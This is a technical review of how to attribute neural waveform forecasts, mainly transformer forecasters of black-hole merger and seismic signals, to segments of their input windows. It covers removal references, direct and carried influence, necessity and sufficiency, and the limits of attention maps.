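# Which input time segments a neural waveform forecaster relies on: methods of attribution and how far to trust them

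## Waveform forecasters and three gravitational-wave examples

A waveform forecaster is a neural network that takes a block of past samples from an oscillating signal, called the input window, and predicts the samples that follow. The horizon of a predicted sample is the number of time steps between it and the end of the window. Researchers have built forecasters for ground motion during earthquakes and for gravitational waves, the faint stretching of space that two black holes send out as they spiral together. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches known continuations, without anyone specifying how to get from window to forecast. A forecaster can therefore be accurate even though its users don't know which stretches of the window, or segments, the forecast depends on. An attribution is a set of numbers meant to show which segments those are.

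### Predicting one step and predicting many

A one-step forecaster takes the true samples up to some moment and predicts the next one. This is fairly easy on a smooth, finely sampled wave, because a short extrapolation from the last few samples already gets close. Longer forecasts are usually autoregressive. The network predicts one step, appends it to the sequence, and predicts the next step from the longer sequence. *Forecasting Seismic Waveforms* (Esmail, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes an earthquake model that takes about 338 seconds of ground motion and continues it for about 202 seconds. The start of the forecast is accurate, but early errors compound because each predicted piece becomes input for the next.

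Training normally avoids the feedback through teacher forcing, which gives the network the true earlier values at every step, regardless of its predictions. Khan, Huerta and Zheng (2022), in *Interpretable AI forecasting for numerical relativity waveforms*, use teacher forcing because it makes training more stable and faster to converge. After training, they switch it off, and the network has only its own predictions to build on.

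Attributions can change with the switch from true earlier values to the network's own predictions. When the network is given true values, it may get most of what it needs from the sample just before, so the input window can look unimportant. In free running, that preceding sample is a prediction that depends on the input window, so information from the window reaches late predictions both directly and through earlier ones.

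### The signal of two merging black holes

Two black holes in orbit lose energy to gravitational waves. During this long stage, called the inspiral, they circle closer and faster, and the wave grows stronger and higher in frequency. The two then join in the merger, and Khan and colleagues set time zero at the peak of the wave's amplitude. In the final stage, the ringdown, the single remaining black hole settles down and the wave dies away.

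A waveform's duration is proportional to the total mass of the pair, so doubling both masses makes the same waveform last twice as long. Researchers therefore measure time in units of the total mass, M, where one solar mass corresponds to 4.93 microseconds. For a binary of 60 solar masses, 100M is about 0.03 seconds and 5000M is about 1.5 seconds. A forecaster whose input window ends at −100M has to predict the strongest and fastest-changing part of the signal from the long, regular part before it.

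Accurate merger waveforms come from numerical relativity, which solves Einstein's equations by computer simulation. Because these simulations take a lot of computing time, Khan and colleagues trained on a surrogate, a fast model called NRHybSur3dq8 that was fitted to 104 simulations. Tiki, Pham and Huerta (2024) used the same surrogate in *Sequence modeling of higher-order wave modes*. The surrogate covers non-precessing binaries, in which the spins of the black holes line up with the orbital axis and the orbital plane keeps its direction. In Khan and colleagues' data, the mass ratio and the two spins fix the shape of the whole noise-free waveform. Many different segments may each contain enough information to determine these three numbers, so in principle a forecaster could rely on any of them.

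### From input window to forecast inside a transformer

The transformer is a network design first developed for language processing. Khan and colleagues use a version in which an encoder processes the input window and a decoder produces the forecast.

Each time step enters as one number, the height of the wave. Attention, the central operation of the design, ignores order: shuffle the inputs and the outputs shuffle with them. Khan and colleagues therefore append a positional encoding to each sample, a list of *d* = 128 fixed numbers that depend only on the position *p*:

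$$PE(p,2i)=\sin\!\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),\qquad PE(p,2i+1)=\cos\!\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/d}}\right).$$

The result is a vector $x_p$ of 129 numbers, only one of which comes from the signal, so blanking out a segment by setting the signal to zero leaves the other 128 in place. Tiki and colleagues embed the wave's two polarisations, its "plus" and "cross" patterns of stretching, separately in this way and join the results. CBS-GPT, the model in *Compact Binary Systems Waveform Generation with Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), instead cuts the wave into short blocks called tokens, usually of four points, and learns its positional code during training.

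Three learned matrices then turn each vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i=W_q x_i,\qquad k_j=W_k x_j,\qquad v_j=W_v x_j.$$

The inner product of a query and a key gives a score for the pair, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad h_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j.$$

For each *i* the weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output $h_i$ is a weighted average of the values. (In this formula *d* is the length of the query and key vectors.)

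In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. The encoder applies it to the input window, so its output vector at −3000M, for example, already contains information from the rest of the window. The decoder applies it to the samples before the one it must predict, and a mask has to hide later positions so that the decoder cannot use the true answers during training. Tiki and colleagues add minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes its weight zero. Shi and colleagues write their mask as a multiplication by zero. Taken literally, this would give later positions a score of 0 and therefore a positive weight, although they state that these positions receive none. A re-implementation should use the additive form.

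Cross-attention connects the encoder and decoder, taking its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. In Khan and colleagues' model, the attention weights form a table with 115 rows, one for each predicted step, and about 2,450 columns, one for each input sample. Plots of what such a model "looks at" usually show this table. The attention operation runs in several parallel copies, called heads, each with its own matrices and its own table. Khan and colleagues use 12 heads, and Tiki and colleagues use 10. The network combines the heads' outputs, sends each position through a small feed-forward network, and converts the final vectors back into wave heights with a one-dimensional convolution.

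CBS-GPT uses a single stack of masked self-attention blocks for both the input window and the forecast, with no separate encoder for the window. The attention weights from predicted tokens to input tokens therefore take the place of the cross-attention table.

### Overlap, and what it hides

All three groups score their forecasts by overlap, the normalised inner product of the true waveform $h_t$ and the predicted waveform $h_p$ after the best alignment. In Khan and colleagues' version,

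$$\mathcal{O}(h_t,h_p)=\max_{t_c,\phi_c}\frac{\langle h_t,\;h_p[t_c,\phi_c]\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle h_t,h_t\rangle\,\langle h_p,h_p\rangle}},$$

where $t_c$ is a shift in time and $\phi_c$ a shift in phase. A perfect match gives 1. If the comparison covers the forecast alone, a prediction with the right shape but the wrong overall amplitude loses nothing, and neither does one that arrives uniformly late.

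Khan and colleagues do not compare the forecast alone. They join it to the true input and compute the overlap over the whole span from −5000M to 130M, of which 4900M, more than 95%, is correct by construction. How far this raises the score depends on how much of the signal's energy (its summed squared amplitude) lies in the forecast stretch. Call that fraction *f*, let *o* be the overlap on the forecast stretch without realignment, and suppose that the forecast has the right total energy. Then the overlap over the whole span, before any realignment, is

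$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{whole}}=1-f\,(1-o).$$

With *f* = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, a forecast with *o* = 0.95 scores 0.99 and one with *o* = 0.90 scores 0.98. But the true input also fixes the alignment, so a late merger lowers the score in a way that it would not if only the forecasts were compared. Even so, a score of 0.99 does not mean an overlap of 0.99 on the part the network had to predict.

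The other groups' scores follow slightly different rules, so the headline numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three models. Tiki and colleagues maximise over a time shift only, and their definition gives no time range for the comparison. Shi and colleagues' published formula takes the square root of the normalised inner product. If their code does the same, a reported overlap of 0.981 corresponds to an inner product of about 0.962.

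### Three models, 2022 to 2025

| | Khan and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Tiki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input window | −5000M to −100M | for massive black holes, 4,000 or 200 points up to the merger | −5000M to −100M |
| Forecast | −100M to 130M | for massive black holes, the next 200 points | −100M to 130M |
| Training waveforms | about 1.5 million | 1.6 million per model | 14,440,761 |
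| Network | encoder and decoder, 12 heads | one stack of 36 blocks, 32 heads | encoder and decoder, 10 heads, 362,722 parameters |
| Mean overlap on test set | above 0.99 | 0.807 to 0.992, by source and window | 0.996 |

Khan and colleagues use only the dominant component of the wave, with mass ratios up to 8 and spins up to 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. They sample the wave every 2M, which gives about 2,450 input samples and 115 output steps. Training took three and a half hours on 128 graphics processors. On about 190,000 test waveforms, the mean and median overlap both exceed 0.99. Fewer than 10% fall below 0.98, mostly at the edges of the parameter range. Tiki and colleagues later put the lowest of these overlaps at 0.6, so a few forecasts fail badly even though the comparison includes the true input.

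A later start makes the task easier. When the forecast begins at −60M, the mean and median scores rise above 0.996 and fewer than 2.4% of cases fall below 0.98. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, since a later start leaves more true waveform in the comparison. Khan and colleagues also trained separate models for the shorter forecasts. The model trained to start at −60M did slightly worse from that point on than the one trained to start at −80M, so a forecaster may be weakest at the edge of its target. They add that chance variation between training runs makes such small differences hard to measure.

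For CBS-GPT, Shi and colleagues simulate signals as LISA, a planned space-based detector, would record them, including the distortions added by the instrument and its noise-cancelling processing. They trained separate models for massive black-hole binaries, for small objects spiralling into a massive black hole (extreme mass-ratio inspirals) and for pairs of white dwarfs in our galaxy. At the stated width of 2,048, the attention matrices alone contain about 600 million numbers. With a window of 1,000 tokens and a forecast of 50, the mean overlaps are 0.981 for massive binaries, 0.912 for extreme mass-ratio inspirals and 0.991 for white dwarfs. When they retrained with 50-token windows, the mean overlaps were 0.990, 0.807 and 0.992, respectively.

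For massive binaries, CBS-GPT's input window ends at the merger, so the network forecasts only what comes after the peak, whereas the other two models must forecast the peak. Its samples are also five seconds apart regardless of mass, so the 200 predicted points always span 1,000 seconds. That is roughly 640M for the lightest binaries in the training set, at about 10^5.5 solar masses, and 20M for the heaviest, at 10^7. The last 200 points therefore cover very different physical stretches in different examples, and an attribution averaged over points would mix them.

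Tiki and colleagues, who revised their paper in June 2025, take on a harder version of Khan and colleagues' task. They predict both polarisations, add the viewing angle as a fourth parameter, and include higher-order modes, the weaker components that become prominent when the masses are unequal or the observer sees the orbit from the side. The network is small relative to its data, with about 40 training waveforms for every trainable parameter (their discussion prints the ratio as 40,000 to 1). All 840,000 test waveforms have an overlap of at least 0.85, and 7.15% fall below 0.99. This robustness depends partly on a switch added by hand, which sends exactly edge-on cases to separate layers because the cross polarisation vanishes there. Without the switch, the lowest overlap drops to 0.585, though the mean falls only from 0.996 to 0.994.

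The time step is easy to misread. The paper describes keeping every other step of the original input sequences, but it also refers to 5,130 steps per waveform and a decoder shift of 1M. Before building a lag-by-horizon map, a table of attributions with input time on one axis and predicted time on the other, it would be worth checking the released code for the spacing on each axis.

The harder test uses 521 waveforms from actual simulations, with mass ratios up to 15 and spins up to 0.998, well outside the training range. Tiki and colleagues report a median overlap of 0.969 and a mean of 0.902 in their results section, but swap the two figures in their introduction. The results section is very probably right, because the abstract and discussion give the same median, and a minority of poor forecasts would pull the mean below the median. The poor forecasts do not cluster outside the training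 range, and none occur when the observer looks almost straight down on the orbit, where the median overlap reaches 0.998. The simulated waveforms also contain modes missing from the training data, which may explain some of the failures.

### Newer forecasters

The best documented of the newer waveform forecasters is the second version of the earthquake model SeismoGPT, which Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Driven Forecasting of three-Component Seismograms Using Transformer Architectures*. They trained it on part of a set of 3.9 million synthetic records. Like CBS-GPT, it is a single masked stack, and it has about 26 million parameters. They score only the predicted stretch, using a normalised correlation without realignment, which avoids the inflation in Khan and colleagues' figure. The median correlation is between 0.93 and 0.97, but the mean falls as low as 0.81.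 Failed forecasts usually still look like seismograms but have drifted out of phase with the true ones.

Esmail and colleagues also varied how much of the record the network receives. The window always starts when the P wave, the fastest seismic wave, arrives. Accuracy is low if the window closes before the slower S wave arrives, rises sharply once the window includes that arrival, and levels off when the window is about 50% longer than that. This is useful evidence about how much signal a good forecast needs, but weaker evidence about which parts of a given window the network uses, because lengthening the window both adds new information and moves the start of the forecast.

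Some recent models relate source parameters to waveforms instead of continuing a signal from an input window. *A high-precision Transformer model for precessing binary black-hole merger waveforms* (Dong, 2026) maps the mass ratio and spins directly to the waveform, even for binaries whose orbital plane wobbles. *GraviBERT* (Benedikt and Saltas, 2025) does the reverse and infers source parameters from the waveform.

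General-purpose forecasters, which are trained on many kinds of time series, have attracted more interpretability work, though much of it examines the networks' internal representations. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) tests for concepts such as trend and level shift in the networks' layers, and *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) uses series from known dynamical laws to study internal representations and how forecasts respond.

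*Context parroting* (2025) is the work closest to the question of segments. It studies a simple strategy of finding an earlier stretch of the window that resembles the present and copying what came after it. This strategy beats leading general-purpose models on chaotic systems. A forecaster that worked this way would depend heavily on the stretch it copied from, and copying could work well for the nearly constant tone of a white-dwarf pair. Copying cannot produce a merger when the window ends at −100M, because the window contains no earlier merger. The forecaster has to infer the merger from whatever the inspiral reveals about the masses and spins.

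### Why the segments matter

Knowing which segments a forecaster uses helps with debugging. A network that depends almost entirely on the last few samples before the boundary will forecast less well if those samples are noisy or missing, and this weakness won't show up in an average overlap on clean data. Attribution can also help in judging forecasts outside the training range, as with Tiki and colleagues' simulated binaries, where it matters whether the network relies on a part of the inspiral that still determines the merger in the same way. The most ambitious use is to draw conclusions about physics, as Tiki and colleagues do when they connect their model's sensitivity to the late inspiral with the growing effect of spin as the black holes approach each other. That inference requires an attribution that is true of the model, and the published ones do not obviously agree. In Khan and colleagues'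 attention maps, the weight for the ringdown falls on the early inspiral, while in Tiki and colleagues' masking experiment, the stretch just before the forecast mattered most.

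## Deciding what to attribute, to which segments, and against what reference

Two attributions can disagree because they measure different things. Khan and colleagues plotted attention weights for each predicted step, while Tiki and colleagues set stretches of the input to zero and measured how far the overlap fell. These methods could highlight different segments even in the same network. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that a fitted predictor does not determine an explanation by itself. The analyst must also choose which quantity to divide among the segments and which background to compare it with.

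Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods all simulate removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effects of many possible removals. With a forecaster, the analyst also has to decide which predicted samples to explain and whether the network runs on its own earlier predictions.

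### Four forecasters with identical predictions

Take a cosine that repeats every 12 steps, $x(t)=\cos(2\pi t/12+\varphi)$, and four forecasters that predict $x(t+1)$:

- A computes $\sqrt{3}\,x(t)-x(t-1)$.
- B copies $x(t-11)$.
- C averages the predictions of A and B.
- D uses A's rule unless the last two samples are both zero, in which case it copies $x(t-11)$.

All four are exact. A's rule follows from the identity $\cos(\theta+\delta)+\cos(\theta-\delta)=2\cos\delta\cos\theta$, because one step is 30 degrees and 2 cos 30° is √3. B is exact because $x(t-11)$ lies one full period before the target, and C averages two correct answers. D always follows A's rule because the cosine is never zero at two neighbouring samples.

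No test on cosines of this period, whatever their phases and amplitudes, can distinguish the four. Adding 0.1 to $x(t-11)$ alone separates A, B and C, because A's prediction stays the same while B's rises by 0.1 and C's by 0.05. But the altered input is no longer a cosine. D still behaves like A here, and differs only when the last two samples are both zero, as they are when an analyst blanks them out. Finding out what a forecaster relies on therefore requires using unnatural inputs or examining its internal computation.

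Forecast accuracy is a poor guide in less artificial cases too. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system with three variables and known equations. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data, but when they compared its sensitivities and attributions with references computed from the equations, they found that the two could differ most where the forecasts were best.

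### Direct influence and influence carried by earlier predictions

A predicts only one step, so a longer forecast has to feed its predictions back in. At horizon 2 it computes $\sqrt3\,\hat x(t+1)-x(t)$, where the hat marks a prediction. Substituting the formula for $\hat x(t+1)$ gives $2x(t)-\sqrt3\,x(t-1)$. Repeating the substitution expresses every later prediction in terms of the same two input samples:

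| Horizon | Total weights on x(t), x(t−1) | Direct | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73, −1 | 1.73, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, −1.73 | −1, 0 | 3, −1.73 |
| 3 | 1.73, −2 | 0, 0 | 1.73, −2 |
| 4 | 1, −1.73 | 0, 0 | 1, −1.73 |
| 5 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| 6 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |

Direct influence is the effect of an input sample on a prediction when the earlier predictions stay fixed. Carried influence is the effect that passes through those earlier predictions. If $g_h$ is the rule that computes step $h$ from the input window and the predictions so far, then

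$$\frac{d\hat x_{t+h}}{dx_j}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial g_h}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\frac{\partial g_h}{\partial \hat x_{t+k}}\,\frac{d\hat x_{t+k}}{dx_j}}_{\text{carried}}.$$

Under teacher forcing, A receives the true values of $x(t+1)$, $x(t+2)$ and so on, so only its direct dependence on the original input remains. From horizon 3 onwards, A's weight on that input is zero, although in free running the whole forecast comes from it.

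The zero at horizon 5 has a different cause. There $x(t)$ affects the two preceding predictions, and its effects cancel exactly. A zero total therefore doesn't show that a sample plays no part in the computation.

B instead copies straight from the window up to horizon 12, so all its influence is direct. At horizon 13 it copies its own first prediction, so all its influence is carried.

An analyst can measure a segment's total influence by changing the segment and letting the model forecast from its own new predictions. To isolate the direct influence, they keep the changed window but feed in the earlier predictions from the unchanged run. Subtracting the direct influence from the total gives the influence carried through earlier predictions. In an encoder-decoder transformer, a segment can directly influence the forecast at every horizon, because the encoder's output stays available throughout.

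In Tiki and colleagues' set-up, input can also reach the forecast through the decoder. The decoder's input begins at −101M, one step before the forecast starts, so it repeats the last sample of the encoder's window. Blanking the final segment in the encoder alone leaves that sample in the decoder, so anyone repeating the experiment should say whether they blanked both copies.

### One sample, a stage, or the whole forecast

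Most attribution methods explain a single number, as Higgs and colleagues point out, but a forecast contains many. That number could be one predicted sample, or the sum or mean of several. Sums can be misleading when the signal oscillates. Over horizons 1 to 12, A's weights on $x(t)$ add up to zero, and so do its weights on $x(t-1)$. An attribution of the summed forecast would therefore give both samples no credit, even though they determine every value in the sum.

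The ringdown takes up about 65 of the 115 predicted steps in Khan and colleagues' model. Attribution for a whole stage like this requires a quantity in which positive and negative values don't cancel, such as the stage's energy, frequency or decay rate. For the merger, the height or time of the peak is a natural choice. Removal-based methods work with any of these, because they only involve recomputing the quantity after each change to the input. Gradient methods also require the quantity to vary smoothly with the forecast.

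The alternative is to attribute each predicted sample separately and then combine the results. Higgs and colleagues do this for their plots by summing absolute values. This keeps positive and negative influences from cancelling, but it discards the sign of each influence, and the families of methods they compared differed most sharply in sign.

Attributing each predicted sample separately gives a lag-by-horizon map, whose entry $\Phi_{j,h}$ is the attribution of input segment $j$ for the prediction at horizon $h$. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) argue in *NVExplain* that multi-step forecasts need this detail because the inputs that matter for the next step can differ from those that matter later. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) also produces attributions by input time and horizon.

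The toy forecasters have easily recognisable maps. With input time down the side and predicted time along the top, A's map has two horizontal bands, at the last two input samples, whose values rise and fall with the horizon. B's map is a diagonal line, because the sample it copies moves one step forward in the window with each step of the forecast. If the vertical axis instead showed the distance back from the predicted sample, B's diagonal would become a horizontal line at 12. Every map therefore needs a label giving the point from which lags are measured.

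Khan et al. and Shi et al. both plot attention with input time on the vertical axis and predicted time on the horizontal. Their plots are laid out like a lag-by-horizon map, but attention weights may not measure contributions. In such a map, raw attributions for the late ringdown will usually be small because the wave is small, and rescaling each horizon to the same total hides that difference.

### The prediction or its error

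Let $F(S)$ be the prediction when only the segments in a set $S$ keep their real values, and let $D$ be the set of all segments. Covert and colleagues distinguish several quantities that an explanation can divide up, of which three apply to a single forecast:

$$u(S)=F(S),\qquad v(S)=-\ell\big(F(S),y\big),\qquad w(S)=-\ell\big(F(S),F(D)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the true outcome and $\ell$ is an error measure, such as the squared difference. Prediction-based attribution uses $u$ and shows which segments pushed the forecast up or down. Error-based attribution uses $v$ and shows which segments made the forecast more accurate. The quantity $w$ measures how far the forecast moves from the full-input forecast in either direction. Both $u$ and $w$ can be computed without $y$.

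A hypothetical example shows how far $u$ and $v$ can diverge. Suppose segment P adds 1.5 to a prediction and segment Q subtracts 0.3, giving a forecast of 1.2. A prediction-based attribution gives Q a contribution of −0.3 whatever the true value is. But whether Q improves the forecast depends on the true value, even with the same network, input and forecast. If the true value is 1.0, removing Q raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.25, so Q helped. If the true value is 1.6, removing Q lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0.01, so Q did harm.

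This makes error-based attribution retrospective, as Zhao and colleagues say of their own method. It cannot explain a forecast before the merger has happened, but it is well suited to debugging. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares it with prediction-based attribution on a model that predicts mortality. Removing the features that error-based attribution had marked as harmful lowered the model's average error, and prediction-based attribution offered no way to do this.

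Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the choice affects when the important inputs occur. They compared the two kinds on nine combinations of dataset and model, each with a 24-step window, and the average time of the important inputs moved by at most 0.3 steps. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because they averaged absolute values, which hides changes of sign, and most of their profiles were nearly flat, which would keep the average time near the middle of the window anyway.

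Overlap is an error measure, so Tiki and colleagues' masking results are error-based. Because overlap is insensitive to errors in overall amplitude and timing, an attribution of overlap can be insensitive to them too.

### Single samples or segments

Khan and colleagues' window has about 2,450 samples, so a map with an entry for each pair of input sample and predicted step would have more than 280,000 entries. Dividing the window into 49 segments of 100M reduces that to 5,635. Single samples are also awkward units on a finely sampled wave, because replacing one creates a spike that no training waveform contains, and its neighbours still show roughly what the value was.

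Segments that are too long don't show which part of the input a forecaster relies on. If one segment covers the last 12 samples, it contains everything the four toy forecasters use at horizon 1, and all four get the same attribution. Two segments of six samples each are enough to distinguish A from B.

Black-hole signals complicate this further because their cycles shorten. The leading-order formula for an equal-mass pair without spin gives a cycle of roughly 200M at −5000M and about 45M at −100M. A 100M segment therefore holds half a cycle at the start of Khan and colleagues' window and about two cycles at the end. Segments with equal numbers of cycles would avoid this, but they would differ in duration, and longer segments tend to receive more attribution because they contain more samples. It seems sensible to try both divisions and see whether the same part of the inspiral stands out.

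The choice of unit can also change the total credit that a group of inputs receives. In a synthetic test, Zhao and colleagues gave a forecaster two noisy copies of the same signal and measured how much the error rose when they removed both. The pair's total credit was roughly 100% of that rise when the units were single values, but about 350% when each unit was a variable's whole history. The researchers note that removing a whole history at once pushes the input far from realistic data.

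### The reference value

A network needs a full input window, so "removing" a segment means replacing it with reference values. In a forecaster like A, which is a weighted sum, a sample with weight $\beta_i$, value $x_i$ and reference value $r_i$ contributes $\beta_i(x_i-r_i)$ to the difference between the real prediction and the reference prediction.

Suppose that $x(t-1)=0.87$ and $x(t)=0.5$. The wave is falling, and A predicts 0. Against a reference of zeros, $x(t)$ contributes +0.87 and $x(t-1)$ contributes −0.87. If the reference is instead a rising wave with $x(t-1)=0$ and $x(t)=0.5$, A predicts 0.87 for the reference. The two waves have the same latest sample, so $x(t)$ contributes nothing and $x(t-1)$ accounts for the entire difference between the predictions. Both attributions are correct, because each explains the prediction in contrast to a different input. *The Explanation Game*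 (2019) recommends reading attributions in general as contrasts of this kind.

The reference can be chosen to suit the purpose. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses three references for signals from several pressure sensors. The first is zero throughout. The second removes each sensor's constant offset but keeps the variation over time, so the attribution measures the effect of the offsets. The third replaces each signal with its mean, so the attribution measures the effect of the variation. A gravitational wave oscillates around zero, so its mean and zero are nearly the same, and switching between them is a weak robustness check.

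A long run of zeros is also very unlike an inspiral. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes it as a critical flaw of masking that the altered series often falls outside the range of realistic data, where the model's output is an unreliable guide. D is an extreme case, since zeros switch it to another rule. Tiki and colleagues' network has a similar built-in switch for edge-on binaries, which an analyst might trigger by setting the cross polarisation to zero across the whole window.

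More realistic replacements include the matching segment from another waveform, an average over many such replacements, and a segment generated to fit the rest of the window. When Zhao and colleagues switched from the training mean to an average over replacements drawn from the data, the average time of the important inputs moved by at most 1.4 steps out of 24. With replacements fitted to the remaining inputs, it moved by about one step or less in eight of nine cases and by three steps in the ninth. The nearly flat profiles also limit this comparison.

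Trying several references takes little compute compared with training a forecaster. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tests six established replacements and a grid of constants from −2 to 2, on series scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A similar grid would show whether a result on waveforms depends on using zero as the reference.

### What the forecaster uses, what it needs, and what would be enough

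"Which segments does the model rely on?" can mean three things:

- Which segments does the model compute its prediction from on this input?
- Which segments would the prediction suffer without?
- Which segments would be enough on their own?

The answers differ for D. On any cosine, D computes its prediction from the last two samples. Those samples aren't necessary, because if an analyst sets both to zero, D copies $x(t-11)$ and its prediction is still exact. The sample $x(t-11)$ would be enough on its own, although D doesn't use it when the input is intact.

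Removing one segment from the full input tests whether the forecaster needs it, and in Covert and colleagues' notation the effect is $u(D)-u(D\setminus\{i\})$. Adding the segment to an otherwise empty input tests whether it is enough by itself, with effect $u(\{i\})-u(\varnothing)$. Neither effect necessarily describes how the network processes the intact input. To study that, an analyst has to examine the network's response to small changes or its internal workings.

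Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, consider necessity and sufficiency the building blocks of all successful explanations. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines them exactly. A set of inputs is sufficient if the prediction stays within a tolerance ε of the original when everything outside the set is replaced. It is necessary if replacing the set brings the prediction within ε of the prediction for a fully replaced input. This definition of necessity is demanding. In C, replacing $x(t-11)$ with zero removes B's half of the prediction but leaves A's half intact, so $x(t-11)$ is not necessary, even though the forecast is badly wrong without it.

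A sufficient set can also stop being sufficient when more of the input is restored. With zeros as the reference, $x(t-11)$ alone is enough for D. If $x(t)$ is restored as well, D goes back to A's rule with a zero in place of $x(t-1)$, which usually gives the wrong answer. The same work therefore has a stricter term, super-sufficient, for a set that remains sufficient whatever else is added to it. For D, the last two samples are super-sufficient, but $x(t-11)$ is only sufficient.

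### True to the model or true to the data

One way to replace a segment ignores what the rest of the window contains, while another uses the rest to infer what the missing segment was probably like. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call these interventional and observational, and write the value of knowing a set of inputs $S$ as

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big],\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

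The *do* operator sets the known inputs directly, so the other inputs no longer depend on them. Interventional attribution assigns zero to an input that the model doesn't use, but it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Observational attribution keeps the combinations realistic, but it can assign importance to an unused input because it is correlated with a used one.

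Chen and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with a linear model of mortality that did not include body mass index. Interventional attribution gave body mass index no credit, but observational attribution gave it some because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. The same would happen with forecaster B. The cosine reverses sign after half a cycle, so $x(t-5)$ is exactly $-x(t-11)$, and either value determines the other. An observational method has to credit them equally, even though B uses only one of them.

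Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between interventional and observational attribution depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, which lowered the predicted risk much more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of those 40. The loan experiment is more an illustration of the distinction than a test of it, because it measures success by the model's own response, which favours the interventional ranking almost by design.

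The gap between the two is unusually wide for noise-free waveforms. Three numbers fully determine each of Khan and colleagues' signals, so the rest of the window nearly always reveals what a missing segment contained. An ideal observational replacement would therefore restore the original segment, and the forecast would hardly change. Any accurate forecaster would then appear not to rely on any particular segment, regardless of which ones it used.

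Interventional replacement is therefore the better method for finding which segments a given network relies on. Which parts of the inspiral carry information about the merger is a question about the data, and one could answer it with a different network or with none. Interventional replacement describes the model's behaviour faithfully, but, as D shows, some of the inputs it tests would never occur in use.

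## Reading attention maps and testing them by blocking attention

An attention map takes almost no extra work to obtain, because the network computes the weights for every forecast and the analyst only has to save them. Khan and colleagues based their claim about the ringdown on such a map. But a map only shows where a layer's attention weight falls, and it takes further experiments to find out whether the forecast depends on what lies there.

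### Extracting and plotting the weights

For a model with an encoder and a decoder, the procedure has four steps:

1. Let the forecaster run freely on one input window and save the cross-attention weights after the last step, one table per head. The decoder's mask keeps earlier rows from changing as the forecast grows, so the final table contains every row.
2. Transpose each table, so that input time runs along the vertical axis and predicted time along the horizontal one. Each column then adds up to 1.
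3. Draw the input wave beside the vertical axis and the forecast along the horizontal one.
4. Divide every weight by the uniform weight, which is 1 over the number of input samples.

In Khan and colleagues' model, the uniform weight is 1/2,450, or about 0.0004. A weight of 0.002 is therefore about five times the uniform value, even though it looks negligible. A head with no preference would still place 20% of its weight on the last 1000M of the window, because a fifth of the samples lie there. Readers can't see either fact from a colour scale that runs from the smallest weight to the largest.

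A plot of attention weights can mislead in two ways. PyTorch's standard attention layer returns weights averaged over heads by default, so if one head attends mostly to the early inspiral and another to the late inspiral, the plot looks diffuse. The time axis can also be off by one because, as Tiki and colleagues point out, the column for one decoder step shows the attention used to predict the next step.

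For CBS-GPT, the analyst takes the rows for the predicted tokens from one self-attention block, and these rows include weights on earlier predictions as well as on the input. In the encoder-decoder models, cross-attention must distribute all its weight over the input window, even when a head contributes nothing useful.

### Diffuse attention, then the early inspiral

Khan and colleagues show the cross-attention of one head for a binary with mass ratio 6.8 and spins of 0.718 and 0.574. For the late inspiral and merger, the attention spreads over the whole window and occasionally shifts towards the early or late inspiral. They write that for the ringdown, all of the attention moves to the early inspiral. An appendix shows all 12 heads for the same binary, with a caption calling the behaviour very consistent across the parameter range, but they give no measure of that consistency. Their companion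 website shows several more waveforms, but for only one of the 12 heads.

Tiki and colleagues plot attention for a randomly chosen head and waveform. Their cross-attention is also diffuse, but they interpret it differently. The patterns tend to follow the input wave's amplitude and change little with the binary's parameters, so the team cautions against overinterpreting the plots and offers them only as diagnostic and teaching aids.

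Both groups therefore found maps that vary little from one binary to another. Khan and colleagues present this as a sign of stable behaviour, while Tiki and colleagues count it against the maps as explanations. The second reading seems safer, because a map that hardly changes with mass ratio and spin might equally reflect a learned rule that works for every binary or the time codes and general shape that all inspirals share.

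### Grids and diagonals in CBS-GPT

Shi and colleagues average the attention weights over all 32 heads in the last of CBS-GPT's 36 blocks. For extreme mass-ratio inspirals and white-dwarf pairs, whose signals continue throughout the forecast, the resulting map forms a grid that follows the phase of the wave and widens as the frequency falls. For massive black-hole binaries, most of the weight lies near the diagonal, on the merger and the stage after it, with less on the inspiral. Much of this near-diagonal weight falls on the network's own earlier predictions, so it isn't evidence about the input window.

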